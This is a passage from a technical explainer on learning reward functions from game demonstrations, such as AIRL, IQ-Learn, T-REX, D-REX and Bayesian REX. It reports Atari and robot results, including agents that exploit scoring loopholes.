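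The advantage is a legitimate reward, but it mostly says which button the expert would press. If the game's physics changed, it would go on recommending the old buttons. Fu and colleagues therefore also tried a version that splits f into parts:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The terms with h have the form of potential-based shaping, so h can absorb shaping that would otherwise be mixed into the reward. If the game has no randomness, its true reward depends only on the state, and the connections between states meet a technical condition, then g recovers the true reward up to a constant. The aim is to reuse g in a changed game.

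On simulated robots, AIRL imitated about as well as GAIL did. An earlier design that evaluated whole trajectories instead of single steps learned very poorly because its estimates were too noisy.

### From robot joints to pixels

Tucker and colleagues took AIRL from robots to video games, where the input is about 75 times as large as the humanoid's. Besides the size of the input and the abrupt rewards, they gave another reason to expect trouble. An expert dodging an obstacle might swerve sharply left or right, depending on a small detail on the screen. A reward network that can't detect the detail will give both directions similar rewards, and an agent that wavers between them will hit the obstacle.

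The baseline changed AIRL as little as possible. It used convolutional networks, the standard type for images, and chose among buttons instead of continuous forces. It also replaced the reinforcement learning algorithm with PPO, a newer one that does better on Atari when the reward is known. The expert that produced the eight demonstrations had also trained with PPO. The baseline scored some points on Catcher but never beat random play on any Atari game.

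They then made three changes.

AIRL trained the discriminator on the agent's most recent play, which here was only 1,024 steps, and an equal number of steps from the expert. A network that takes in whole screens can learn to separate two such small sets by details unrelated to skill. Tucker and colleagues' first change was to add the agent's earlier play, so that the discriminator trained on several times as many examples.

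The second was to normalise the reward. Reinforcement learning algorithms usually assume that the reward function stays the same, but here it changes whenever the discriminator trains. If the average reward drops from 5 to −2 between rounds, the agent's estimates of what each situation is worth become far too high, and good moves look like mistakes. Tucker and colleagues shifted and rescaled the rewards after each round to keep their mean and spread constant. They argued that this doesn't change which policy is best. Shifting can change it if the agent can affect how long the game lasts, but that is probably a small problem compared with a drifting reward.

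The third was an autoencoder, a network that compresses each frame into a short list of numbers from which it can reconstruct the frame. Tucker and colleagues trained it on frames from random play, which are easy to collect, so that the reward network could use the short list as input and learn from few expert recordings. The policy still received the full screen. Ordinary autoencoders tended to leave out the ball in Pong, because it covers so few pixels that omitting it hardly affects the average error. Because Atari games have few colours, Tucker and colleagues had their network assign each pixel to one of a few classes, each with its own typical shade, and it reproduced the ball much more sharply.

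On Catcher, the best versions came close to the expert. Most of the improvement came from the larger dataset. The autoencoder made no difference to the score, possibly because Catcher's screen is so simple, and giving the reward network the agent's action as well as the screen hardly mattered. Results varied a lot between runs for every version.

Enduro, an Atari racing game, was much harder. It has acceleration, bends and collisions, and the colours of the cars and scenery change during the race. The baseline scored zero, the same as random play. With the larger dataset, the agent scored some points with or without the autoencoder, but far fewer than the expert, which scored over 400. After watching it play, the researchers thought it had learned to accelerate and stay on the road but not to avoid other cars. Because the agent beat random play, the learned reward must have contained something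 useful, though a reward for pressing the accelerator might account for much of the score.

These scores measure the agent that trained alongside the discriminator. Tucker and colleagues did not freeze the final reward and train a new agent on it, so even the good Catcher result doesn't show that the reward would work on its own.

### Checking for memorised frames

Tucker and colleagues checked whether the discriminator had learned anything general about expert play. They recorded new trajectories from the same expert and counted how often the discriminator attributed them to the agent. If it has memorised the eight training trajectories, it will attribute almost any other trajectory to the agent, including new ones from the expert. The researchers treat 50% as the ideal rate and anything higher as overfitting.

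A 50% error rate on new expert play is a sensible target only once the agent plays like the expert. When the agent plays badly, a good discriminator should make far fewer errors. Rates above 50% are more informative, because they mean that the discriminator does worse than chance on new expert play.

In both games, more data sharply reduced the error rate. On Enduro, the autoencoder helped even more. With the smallest dataset, it produced a lower error rate than raw pixels did with a dataset 16 times as large. But the larger dataset still improved the agent's score more than the autoencoder did. Overfitting was therefore only part of the problem, and the researchers suggest that the extra data also helped in a way the test didn't measure.

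### Limiting what the discriminator can use

A discriminator can also be too accurate without overfitting. Early in training, the agent plays so badly that almost any feature distinguishes its play from the expert's. Suppose D is 0.001 for every step the agent takes, whether the paddle is next to the block or at the far end of the screen. The classification is correct, but the reward is the same everywhere, so it gives the agent no direction for improvement. A less certain discriminator that gave 0.4 near the block and 0.2 far from it would be more useful.

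Peng, Kanazawa and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Discriminator Bottleneck*, made the discriminator's classifications less certain by limiting the information it receives. An encoder turns each observation into a short code with random noise in it, and the discriminator receives only the code. Training penalizes codes that carry more information about the observations than a set limit, and the weight of the penalty rises when the codes exceed the limit and falls when they don't. Sorting expert from agent perfectly takes one bit per example, and Peng and colleagues set the limit at 0.5, so the classifications can never be completely certain. The discriminator has to rely on the largest differences between the two kinds of play.

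The bottleneck was tested on a simulated humanoid that learned each move from a single motion-capture clip. On a backflip, the average error in the joint angles was 0.74 radians with GAIL, 0.36 with the bottleneck and 0.26 with a reward written by hand. Also penalising the discriminator for changing too steeply reduced the error to 0.15 for dancing and 0.10 for running, compared with 0.20 and 0.14 for the handwritten reward. Adding a fixed amount of noise to GAIL's discriminator generally helped less.

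The most relevant test for games used a video of a simulated character running, in frames of 64 × 64 pixels, as the demonstration. Only the version with the bottleneck learned to run. Tucker and colleagues named the bottleneck as a promising next step for Atari, but Peng and colleagues did not test it on Atari games, and a video of one running figure is much simpler than Enduro.

### Imitation without a contest

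Another response was to remove the discriminator. *SQIL* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2019) gives the agent a reward of +1 for every step in the expert's recordings and 0 for every step it takes itself. This works because Q-learning, the family of methods that estimates Q, can learn from stored steps that someone else took. The agent's memory starts with the expert's steps, and half of every training batch comes from them.

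The two constants also encourage the agent to return to the recorded situations if it strays, because Q is higher for actions that lead back to steps that earn a reward of +1. Behavioural cloning gives no such incentive. In a driving game, when the car started facing along the track, as in the recordings, cloning scored 698 and SQIL 704, the same as the expert. When the researchers turned the car 90 degrees, cloning drove straight onto the grass and scored −45, while SQIL turned back onto the road and scored 375 (the expert got 480). GAIL scored about the same as random play with the car facing forwards and somewhat worse with it turned. The same Q-learning algorithm trained both the SQIL and GAIL agents, so GAIL's learned reward was probably the problem.

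The average reward for good play falls as the agent improves, because more of its own expert-like steps go into memory with a reward of 0. With the usual settings, an expert-like step still has an average reward of at least 0.5, since half of each batch comes from the expert. Reddy and colleagues found no harm as long as they stopped training once the learning error levelled off.

With 20 demonstrations per game, SQIL beat both cloning and a corrected version of GAIL on the Atari games Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders. The correction changed how GAIL treats the end of a game. Without it, GAIL beat SQIL on Breakout and tied with it on Space Invaders, apparently because GAIL's reward is always positive, which happens to favour staying alive.

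SQIL doesn't learn a reward function. A step earns +1 if the expert took it, whatever happened in the game, so there is no learned rule to inspect or give to another agent. Reddy and colleagues describe their paper as a proof of concept that imitation with constant rewards can work as well as imitation with learned ones. They leave recovering the expert's reward to later work.

Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, recover one while still avoiding the contest. This is the method behind the runner-up in the 2021 Minecraft competition. In GAIL and AIRL, the reward and the policy are separate networks that chase each other. Garg and colleagues observed that Q determines both. The policy chooses actions in proportion to exp Q, and the reward is again Q minus the discounted value of the next state:

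reward = Q(s, a) − γV(s′), where V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a), summed over the actions

If Q is 2 for moving left, and moving left leads to a state with a value of 1, the implied reward is 2 − 0.99 = 1.01. The method then needs to train only one network. It looks for the Q that maximises

average over expert steps of φ(Q(s, a) − γV(s′)) − (1 − γ) × average of V at the start of play

The first part raises the implied reward of what the expert did. The second lowers the value of the starting position, so the network can't do well by raising Q for everything. The function φ discourages extreme rewards. It is usually φ(x) = x − x²/4α, where a smaller α means a heavier penalty. Garg and colleagues prove that this problem has a single best solution, but their proof assumes that Q can take any value in any state, and a neural network is more restricted.

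The aim is still to make the agent's behaviour match the expert's. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) treats GAIL and IQ-Learn as variants of one objective. GAIL reduces the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the agent's behaviour and the expert's, while IQ-Learn reduces the χ² divergence.

Garg and colleagues tested six Atari games with 20 demonstrations each, again recorded from agents trained on the score:

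| Game | IQ-Learn | Demonstrator |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | 19 | 21 |
| Breakout | 320 | 376 |
| Space Invaders | 807 | 823 |
| BeamRider | 3,025 | 4,295 |
| Seaquest | 2,349 | 2,393 |
| Qbert | 12,940 | 11,496 |

These results are far better than any that Tucker and colleagues obtained on Atari. A Breakout score of 320 points is about 1,100% on the human-normalised scale, using the reference scores given earlier. If IQ-Learn counts as IRL, and if the scoring set-ups are comparable, an IRL method has outscored the human tester on at least one Atari game. In the same study, GAIL's scores were still near random after a million steps of practice.

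IQ-Learn's rewards are less convincing than its play. On the simulated robot Hopper, the correlation between the learned reward and the true one was 0.99. On Pong it was 0.67, so the learned reward accounts for less than half of the variation in the true one, even though the agent played almost as well as its demonstrator. Garg and colleagues warn that the learned rewards depend on the game's dynamics, which makes them hard to reuse elsewhere.

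### Has the instability gone away?

Adversarial methods, which train one network to play and another to tell its play from the expert's, are still sensitive to the details of their setup. IQ-Learn shows that it is possible to imitate a strong Atari agent from pixels without training two networks against each other.

Ho and Ermon reported that GAIL matched the expert on the humanoid task. When Garg and colleagues ran a standard implementation of GAIL with ten demonstrations, it scored 372 on their humanoid task, against the expert's 5,313. The two studies used different data and software, but small differences in the task are unlikely to explain a gap that large.

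Researchers were still trying to make GAIL more stable in 2025, and Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis describe a line of proposals for doing so. *Towards Generalisable Imitation Learning Through Conditioned Transition Estimation and Online Behaviour Alignment* (2026) adds that adversarial methods depend heavily on how much the recordings cover, and can push the agent to repeat the expert's path where it no longer fits the situation. Using only a few demonstrations makes this worse.

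Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025), in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, looked at a step that others had mostly neglected, the formula that turns the discriminator's output into a reward. Write x for the log of the ratio between the expert's and the agent's frequencies. AIRL's reward is then x itself, and GAIL's is log(1 + eˣ). Chirra and colleagues had a language model propose new formulas by combining old ones, trained an agent with each of 200 candidates, and kept those whose agents ended up closest to the expert. The winner, which they call DAIL, was

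reward = 0.5 × sigmoid(x) × (tanh(x) + 1)

DAIL's reward always lies between 0 and 1 and is almost zero for bad play. Chirra and colleagues found that x is around −2 when play is close to random. At that value, GAIL's reward is 0.13, which is 18% of the 0.69 it gives when the agent matches the expert. DAIL's reward is less than 1% of what it gives for a match. A GAIL agent therefore keeps getting noticeable rewards for pressing buttons at random, which may be why its training is noisier.

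The search used Space Invaders from MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games on a small grid. The formula then also did better than the older ones on MinAtar's Asterix and Breakout. The picture is less tidy in a further comparison, in which the researchers varied the extra term that keeps the discriminator in check. The scores below are averages over the three games, with random play at 0 and the expert at 1:

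| Extra term | GAIL | DAIL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Weight decay | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Entropy bonus | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| Spectral normalisation | 0.32 | 0.80 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.73 | 0.85 |

DAIL wins in three of the five rows. But GAIL's score ranges from 0.32 to 0.85 depending on the choice of extra term, and DAIL's ranges from 0.12 to 1.33 on Asterix alone. Someone with a new game and no score to check against could not easily tell which setting had worked. Chirra and colleagues say that non-adversarial methods such as IQ-Learn also have a mixed record, and that adversarial methods often do as well or better. They did not test DAIL on the full Atari games, though they say that doing so would be valuable.

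In *Hybrid-AIRL*, Silue, Amaya-Corredor and colleagues (2026) put the reward itself to a harder test, using poker. They learned a reward from records of people, including professionals, playing two-player limit Texas hold'em online, whereas the demonstrator in the Atari experiments above was always an agent trained on the score. They then trained a new agent on the finished reward and had it play against an agent trained on the money won and lost.

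With plain AIRL, an agent trained on the learned reward lost 693 thousandths of a big blind (the larger of the two compulsory bets) per hand. Folding every hand would lose about 750, so the reward was close to worthless. The hybrid method adds some behavioural cloning to the agent's training. Cloning quickly makes the agent resemble the expert, which leaves the discriminator little bad play to learn from, so the method also adds random noise to the agent's actions before they reach the discriminator. An agent trained on the resulting reward won 96 thousandths per hand, and professionals consider 50 a sizeable margin. However, the opponent was weak because the agents had practised only against random play.

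Silue and colleagues could see what had gone wrong with plain AIRL in a simpler task, Mountain Car, where an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. AIRL's reward strongly favoured pushing right, towards the goal, so a new agent trained on it never learned to back up first. The hybrid's reward favoured each direction in the right places. But when they trained the agent by cloning alone, the discriminator no longer learned a useful reward.

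Neither of these newer methods has been tested on images as cluttered as Enduro's. Silue and colleagues' agents receive descriptions of the cards and bets or of the car's position and speed, and MinAtar's grids leave out most of the visual clutter that made Tucker and colleagues' discriminator overfit.

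## Can a reward learned from poor play produce better play?

In the Atari experiments described so far, the demonstrations came from agents that already played well. Ordinary players are often much worse. An agent that learns a reward from their recordings may inherit their weaknesses, or it may infer what they were trying to do and do it better.

### Why the demonstrator sets the ceiling

Suppose a Catcher player rarely leaves the middle of the screen and catches three blocks out of ten. This player makes mistakes all the time if the reward is +1 per catch, but is almost perfect if the reward is +1 per step spent in the middle. A learner that selects the reward under which the recorded button presses are most probable may well infer the second one. An agent trained on that reward will stand in the middle and catch about three blocks out of ten.

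The noisily rational model doesn't prevent this, because it allows only for random mistakes. Staying in the middle is a habit, so the learner will treat it as a goal. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) make this objection to most earlier IRL methods in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*. Those methods look for a reward that justifies the demonstrations, so poor demonstrations lead to poor play.

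*Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* includes a case study in which researchers trained an agent to play a racing game. They grouped screen images into a limited number of states and rewarded the agent for reaching states that appeared in the demonstrations, with a larger reward if it also took the demonstrator's action. Two episodes of expert driving were enough for the agent to reach lap times close to those of professional players. When the demonstrators were overly cautious, the agent drove too cautiously as well.

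A ranking of the recordings gives the learner a way to separate habits from goals. Say there are three made-up recordings of Catcher, each with ten blocks and 100 steps, and someone has watched them and put them in order:

| Recording | Blocks caught | Steps in the middle |
|---|---|---|
| Worst | 2 | 90 |
| Middling | 3 | 85 |
| Best | 5 | 60 |

The learner can reject the reward for staying in the middle, which puts the three recordings in the wrong order, and the zero reward, under which they tie. "+1 per catch" gets the order right, and it would give 10 to a perfect game that nobody recorded. An agent that trains on it can therefore play better than the best recording, which researchers call extrapolation. But the hovering reward from earlier probably gives the same order, so the ranking probably can't distinguish it from "+1 per catch".

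Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, estimated how quickly comparisons narrow down the reward. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, each comparison rules out the weights that would reverse it. A random comparison rules out about half of the wrong weights that remain, so removing a share x of them takes about

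k = log₂(1 / (1 − x))

comparisons. Seven would remove 99%. Comparisons from a real ranking are less informative than random ones because they overlap. If recording A beats B and B beats C, then A's win over C adds nothing. Twelve ranked recordings form 66 pairs, but the 11 comparisons between neighbours imply all the others.

Rankings can show how two worse ways of playing compare, which even perfect demonstrations leave out. Those demonstrations show only that the best play is at least as good as everything else. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) uses this difference to prove that the full set of comparisons narrows the possible rewards strictly more than optimal demonstrations do. The order of the worse options matters if the game changes and the best route closes, because the agent then has to find the second-best route.

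Brown, Goo and Niekum also derived a condition that guarantees that the agent will beat the demonstrator:

best possible return − demonstrator's return > d + 2e / (1 − γ)

Here e is the largest error the learned reward makes in any state, and d measures how far the trained agent's behaviour is from the best behaviour. With γ = 0.99 and an error of at most 0.01 per state, the last term is 2, so the demonstrator must be more than two points below the best possible return, even if d is zero. The worse the demonstrator, the larger the error in the learned reward can be. Checking the condition requires knowing the true reward, so it explains when extrapolation should work but can't be used to confirm that it will work in a particular case.

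### T-REX, step by step

Brown, Goo and colleagues called their method Trajectory-ranked Reward Extrapolation, or T-REX. For the Atari tests, they trained an agent on the true score with PPO, saved copies at regular intervals early in training, and recorded one full game from each of 12 copies. They ranked the 12 games by score and gave the reward-learning network the ranking but not the scores. They also blacked out the score and the number of lives on the screen so that the network couldn't use them.

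Twelve recordings are very few for training a network on images, so T-REX cuts them into clips. It picks two recordings, takes a clip of 50 to 100 observations from each (an observation is a stack of four frames), and labels the clip from the higher-ranked game as the better one. Some of these labels are wrong, since a bad game can contain a good stretch. To reduce these errors, T-REX requires the clip from the better game to start no earlier than the other clip. This avoids comparing the promising end of a bad game with the slow opening of a good one, and also favours rewards that increase as the game progresses. The researchers sampled 6,000 pairs of clips for each video game. Short clips didn't work for Enduro, so they used 2,000 pairs of whole recordings with most frames removed.

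The reward network turns each observation into one number, and T-REX adds up the numbers over each clip. It converts the two sums into a probability with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

probability that clip B is better than clip A = exp(sum for B) / (exp(sum for A) + exp(sum for B))

Suppose the sums are 3 for the worse clip and 5 for the better one. The exponentials are about 20.1 and 148.4, so the network gives the correct label a probability of 148.4 / 168.5 ≈ 0.88. The loss, which training tries to reduce, is minus the logarithm of this probability, or about 0.13. If the sums were swapped, the probability would be 0.12 and the loss 2.13. The wrongly ordered pair would also change the network about seven times as strongly, so training concentrates on the pairs the network gets wrong.

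The probability depends only on the difference between the sums. When two clips are equally long, adding the same constant to every observation's reward doesn't change that difference, so these comparisons can't determine the constant. But the constant can change how the agent plays, as in the earlier example with +3 and −3. In practice, T-REX passes the learned rewards through a function that squeezes them between 0 and 1, so every extra step earns a positive reward.

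Fitting the reward requires no play. Finally, a new agent trains on the reward with PPO for 50 million frames. The reward is frozen during this training, so the agent doesn't face the shifting target that causes trouble in adversarial methods.

The table compares the agent with the best of its 12 demonstrations and with two other methods. One is a form of cloning that guesses the button presses from the video. The other is GAIL, which received the button presses and ten recordings from the copy that produced the best demonstration.

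| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX | Cloning from video | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 568 | 356 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 13 | 0.3 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 8 | 0.3 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 2,167 | 0 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | −21 | −21 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 150 | 0 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 0 | 0 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 88 | 370 |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games. In Breakout, the best demonstration scored about the same as the human tester (105% on the human-normalised scale), while the T-REX agent reached about 760%. In Enduro, T-REX also outscored the expert that Tucker and colleagues used, which scored a little over 400, although the two set-ups may differ. However, these results come from the best of three training runs, which the researchers picked using the true score.

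Some of the seven wins are more convincing than others. Brown and colleagues tested the learned reward on games that were better than any demonstration, and it tracked the true score well in Beam Rider, Breakout, Enduro, Seaquest and Space Invaders. Among the Space Invaders screens they examined, the one with the highest learned reward showed every alien destroyed and the player's barriers intact, although no demonstrator had ever destroyed all the aliens. This is good evidence that the network had learned what counts as progress.

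In Pong, the reward favoured long games in which neither side won clearly. The agent's average score of −2 beat the demonstrator's −6, but the agent still lost more points than it won. In Q*bert, the learned reward tracked the true score poorly, and the agent scored by repeatedly luring an enemy called Coily off the edge of the board, a trick that appeared in none of the demonstrations. Its score was 40 times that of the best demonstration, but this is weak evidence that the reward captured what the demonstrator was trying to do. In Hero, which involves finding a way through a maze, the agent scored nothing.

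Simulated robots showed more clearly what the agent carries over from its demonstrations. The worst recordings of HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, showed it crawling. The T-REX agent crawled too, but went 47 units instead of 12.5. An agent trained on the true reward went 199. With better demonstrations, in which the robot had begun to run upright, the T-REX agent ran upright and went 143. It seems to have continued the trend in the recordings while keeping the demonstrator's style. On the four-legged robot Ant, T-REX went only 7 units with the better set of demonstrations, the best of which had reached 55.

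### Novices and crowd workers

An agent saved at intervals is a convenient demonstrator because its mistakes shrink in a fairly orderly way. People are messier. Brown and colleagues therefore repeated the test with 12 recordings of novice human players for each of five games, still ranked by the true score:

| Game | Average novice recording | Best novice recording | T-REX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 1,275 | 2,600 | 0 |
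| Ms Pacman | 818 | 1,360 | 551 |
| Q*bert | 440 | 875 | 6,869 |
| Space Invaders | 290 | 470 | 1,092 |
| Video Pinball | 2,864 | 4,210 | 20,000 |

The agent beat the best novice recording by large margins in three games, but did worse than the average novice recording in the other two. The researchers point out that both of these games, like Hero, combine mazes with several aims, such as collecting objects while avoiding enemies. In Montezuma's Revenge, the first key is so hard to reach by chance that the agent might have failed even with a good reward.

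The next test replaced the true ranking with human judgement. Workers on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk read a short description of each game's goal, watched pairs of the original 12 recordings, and picked the better one or answered "Not sure". Brown and colleagues collected six answers per pair and used the most common one. They dropped a pair if the top answers tied or if "Not sure" was the most common. This left 54 to 59 comparisons per game. The share of these that were correct ranged from 59% in Enduro to 88% in Breakout, compared with 50% for guessing.

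T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games. The Breakout labels were 88% accurate, and the agent scored 253, slightly more than with the true ranking. The Enduro labels were 59% accurate, and the agent scored 0.03. However, the Beam Rider labels were 63% accurate, and that agent did as well as before (3,457), so accuracy alone doesn't predict success. It may matter which pairs the workers got wrong, since confusing two nearly equal demonstrations does less harm than confusing the best with the worst.

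One could also rank recordings more crudely by when they were made, assuming that later ones are better because people who practise a game usually improve. On the robots, ranking an agent's recordings this way worked about as well in most cases as ranking them by true performance. Brown and colleagues didn't try this on games, but it would suit a player who has kept recordings from the first weeks of learning a game. It would also take far less human effort than collecting preference labels during training. An Atari method by Ibarz and colleagues used 3,400 such labels.

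### Making a ranking out of noise

If all the recordings are about equally good, or nobody has time to rank them, T-REX has nothing to learn from. Brown, Goo and Niekum's answer was Disturbance-based Reward Extrapolation, or D-REX, which makes bad recordings on purpose. It works as follows:

1. Train a clone on the unranked demonstrations by behavioural cloning.
2. Let the clone play, but replace some of its moves with random ones. In the Atari tests, the share of random moves was 2%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, with 20 games at each level.
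3. Rank the games by noise, with the least noisy at the top.
4. Run T-REX on this ranking.

The 100 games yield 4,000 ranked pairs without any human judgement. The method assumes that more noise means worse play. Suppose the clone makes the right move with probability β, and random moves replace a share ε of its moves. If the game has many possible actions and only one is right, the expected share of wrong moves is about 1 − β(1 − ε). For a clone that is right 60% of the time, this is 41% at the lowest noise level, 70% at the middle one and 100% at the highest. Brown and colleagues found that average scores in seven Atari games fell almost steadily as noise increased.

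The network then gives a high reward to whatever disappears as noise increases and a low reward to whatever becomes more common. It can ignore anything equally common at every noise level, such as a decoration on the screen. The weakness is that noise destroys habits as well as skill. In the Catcher example, random button presses would make the player catch fewer blocks and would also move the paddle away from the middle. Both "catch blocks" and "stay in the middle" fit the noise ranking, whereas a person who ranked real games could tell them apart.

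D-REX nevertheless beat its best demonstration in six of seven games:

| Game | Best demonstration | Clone | D-REX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 2,216 | 1,269 | 7,220 |
| Breakout | 59 | 30 | 95 |
| Enduro | 134 | 83 | 248 |
| Pong | 14 | 9 | −9.5 |
| Q*bert | 850 | 1,014 | 22,544 |
| Seaquest | 720 | 530 | 801 |
| Space Invaders | 930 | 427 | 1,123 |

The Q*bert score again comes from a loophole that allows almost unlimited points. In Pong, the agent usually lost, even though the demonstrator usually won. Excluding Q*bert, the average improvement over the best demonstration was 39%, mostly because of Beam Rider. In every game except Pong, the agents also did better than an agent that received +1 for every step it survived.

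The demonstrations differed from those in the T-REX tests, so the two sets of scores aren't directly comparable. Still, T-REX improved much more on its demonstrator in Breakout (about seven times the best demonstration score, compared with 1.6 times) and in Enduro (seven times, compared with 1.9). A real ranking probably contains information that noise can't replace, at least in these games.

### Keeping many rewards instead of one

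T-REX and D-REX each learn a single reward, even though many rewards would explain the ranking about equally well. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) introduces Bayesian REX, which instead keeps a large sample of plausible rewards.

Older Bayesian methods for IRL had to find the best policy for every candidate reward, which would take more than ten hours per candidate for an Atari game. Bayesian REX instead scores each candidate by how well it explains the ranking, using the Bradley–Terry formula, so no agent has to play. It also saves time by changing only the last layer of the network. The researchers train the earlier layers beforehand on the ranking and on side tasks such as predicting the next frame or which button the player pressed. These layers turn each observation into 64 numbers, and the reward is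 a weighted sum of them.

Because of this, the method adds up each recording's 64 numbers only once, and testing a new set of weights then takes a few multiplications. The program starts with some weights, changes them slightly at random, and keeps the change if the new weights fit the ranking better. It sometimes keeps a worse set too, so that over time it visits each set of weights in proportion to its probability. A laptop produced 100,000 candidate rewards in about five minutes.

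With the same 12 demonstrations as T-REX, an agent trained on the average of the candidate rewards scored 391 in Breakout (T-REX scored 221), 5,505 in Beam Rider (3,336) and 1,119 in Space Invaders (1,033). It did slightly worse than T-REX in Seaquest (735 against 747) and clearly worse in Enduro (488 against 587). All five of its scores beat the best demonstration. Training on the single most probable candidate was riskier, since it made little difference in Breakout but lowered the Enduro score to 135. In *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences* (2019), which describes an earlier version of the method, an agent trained on the most probable reward did not beat the best demonstration in Seaquest.

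The sample of rewards can also show when a policy's high predicted return is unreliable. One can calculate the policy's return under every reward in the sample and look at the 5th percentile, the value that 95% of those returns exceed. Brown and colleagues compared partly trained agents with a policy that does nothing. In Beam Rider, doing nothing kept the game running until the emulator stopped it after almost 100,000 steps. In Breakout, the policy never released the ball.

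| Game and policy | Average predicted return | 5th percentile | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider, best partly trained agent | 57.6 | 31.5 | 2,587 |
| Beam Rider, doing nothing | 102.5 | −1,557.1 | 0 |
| Breakout, best partly trained agent | 13.9 | 6.2 | 41 |
| Breakout, agent trained on the most probable reward | 98.2 | −370.2 | 401 |
| Breakout, doing nothing | 41.2 | 1.0 | 0 |

On average, the candidate rewards in Beam Rider score doing nothing higher than real play, probably because many of them give a small positive amount for each step. The 5th percentile of these scores reveals the problem. In Breakout, however, the 5th percentile makes the agent that scores 401 look far riskier than the one that scores nothing, so a cautious user who relied on it would reject the best agent. The demonstrators had never scored more than 32, so the candidates differ in how they score play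 that reaches the upper rows of bricks.

Ranking two more recordings fixed this. The researchers placed one of the strong agent above the original 12 and one of the idle policy below them. After another run, the 5th percentile was 289.1 for the strong agent and −13.5 for the idle policy. This kind of uncertainty is therefore most useful for choosing which recordings to show a person next.

The researchers also recorded a person playing Beam Rider in four ways: playing well, playing badly, steering into enemy fire without shooting, and pretending to play by moving and shooting but deliberately missing enemies. The average predicted returns ranked the four in the same order as the true scores, with pretending to play below playing badly. A reward for looking busy would probably not have produced this order. In Enduro, the predictions also ranked good driving first and deliberately ramming other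 cars last.

Rankings are not always the better source of information. The older Bayesian IRL is practical on small grid worlds, and there it clearly beat Bayesian REX when given more than five optimal demonstrations and no ranking. Bayesian REX always won when the demonstrations were poor but ranked.

### Long games and uneven players

More recent work covers cases where a simple ranking is misleading or unavailable. It has mostly used robots, small grids and descriptions of the game state, so the 2019 and 2020 results above are still the more direct evidence about learning to play from the screen.

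*SPLASH!* (Crowley, Serlin and colleagues, 2025) looks at long games against an opponent, using a simulated game of capture the flag between teams of boats. A team can take the lead and lose it again, so T-REX's rule about when clips start works badly because it favours rewards that only rise. For example, it can label the end of one lost game as better than the start of another, when the score was still level.

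SPLASH compares whole games, keeping only one step in 40. Like D-REX, it ranks games by noise, but it drops any pair in which the less noisy game had a lower score or a worse result. It also requires the reward to be higher at the end of a won game than at the start of either game in the pair, and lower at the end of a lost game. The resulting reward rose when the team captured a flag and fell when the opponent did, while D-REX's reward showed no clear pattern.

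This is useful progress on the reward, but Crowley and colleagues did not train an agent on it, so the paper leaves open whether it produces better play. The policy that won 99 of 100 simulated games, and that they later ran on real boats, was a clone of the human demonstrators, who had won 47 of their 50 games. This clone chose between ready-made behaviours such as "attack" and "guard", whereas a clone that steered the boats directly won only two games. SPLASH also uses the game's score to clean up its ranking. SPLASH's main benefit in a game that has a score would be a reward that changes during the long stretches between captures.

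Another difficulty is that the skill of the recorded players may be unknown. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (2024) estimates each demonstrator's skill along with the reward. Its tests include the game Lunar Lander, and in one experiment its method improved on maximum entropy IRL by an average of 30.3%.

In *Imitating the Imperfect*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) use differences between players to infer which moves are good. They train a network to predict which demonstrator made each move. If one player is better than another, moves more typical of the better player are probably good. The method starts with random estimates of each player's skill, uses them to score the moves, updates each player's estimated skill to the share of their moves that score well, and repeats. The labels can end up reversed, with bad moves labelled as good, so an expert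 checks five moves at the end of this stage.

In the hardest test, only 5% to 15% of each demonstrator's moves came from a fully trained agent. On the Ant robot, the method scored 5,932, compared with 1,440 for GAIL trained on all the data and 5,542 for GAIL trained only on the good moves. For a game with a large archive of public replays, the method might be an easy way to pick out the good play. But Pan and colleagues show only that a learner can find good moves already in the recordings, which is easier than inferring a level of play that nobody demonstrated.

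Finally, players may be equally good overall but at different things. For example, two Catcher players with stiff joysticks might tie because one catches all five blocks on the left and none on the right, while the other does the reverse. Ranking them then gives no information about the reward. The method in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) would instead use how far each player is from the best possible play. Suppose someone can vouch that each earns at least half of the best possible return. If left blocks were worth more than right ones, the second player would earn less than half, and if right blocks were worth more, the first would. The two sides must therefore be worth the same, so these two poor players together are enough to identify the correct reward.

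Kim and colleagues prove that learning a reward from poor play can work in general if the demonstrators' strengths cover enough of the task, even if none of them is close to optimal. They also construct cases in which their method learns the reward almost exactly, while maximum entropy IRL and ranking methods like T-REX stay wrong by a fixed amount. These cases show that such failures can happen, but they don't show how common they are.

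One test used a 20 × 20 grid with 20 shortcuts, and each demonstrator knew only one of them. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the amount by which the truly best route fell short of optimal under the learned reward dropped from 0.389 to 0.043. With maximum entropy IRL, it fell only from 0.564 to 0.550. The method needs a limit on how bad each demonstrator is, and if nobody knows one, the user has to guess and adjust it. In a game without a score, a reliable limit may be harder to get than a ranking, because a viewer can often tell which of two players did better without knowing how well either could have done.

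## Can a reward be learned from gameplay video alone?

Most of the methods described so far use both the demonstrator's button presses and the screen, but T-REX's reward network receives only frames.

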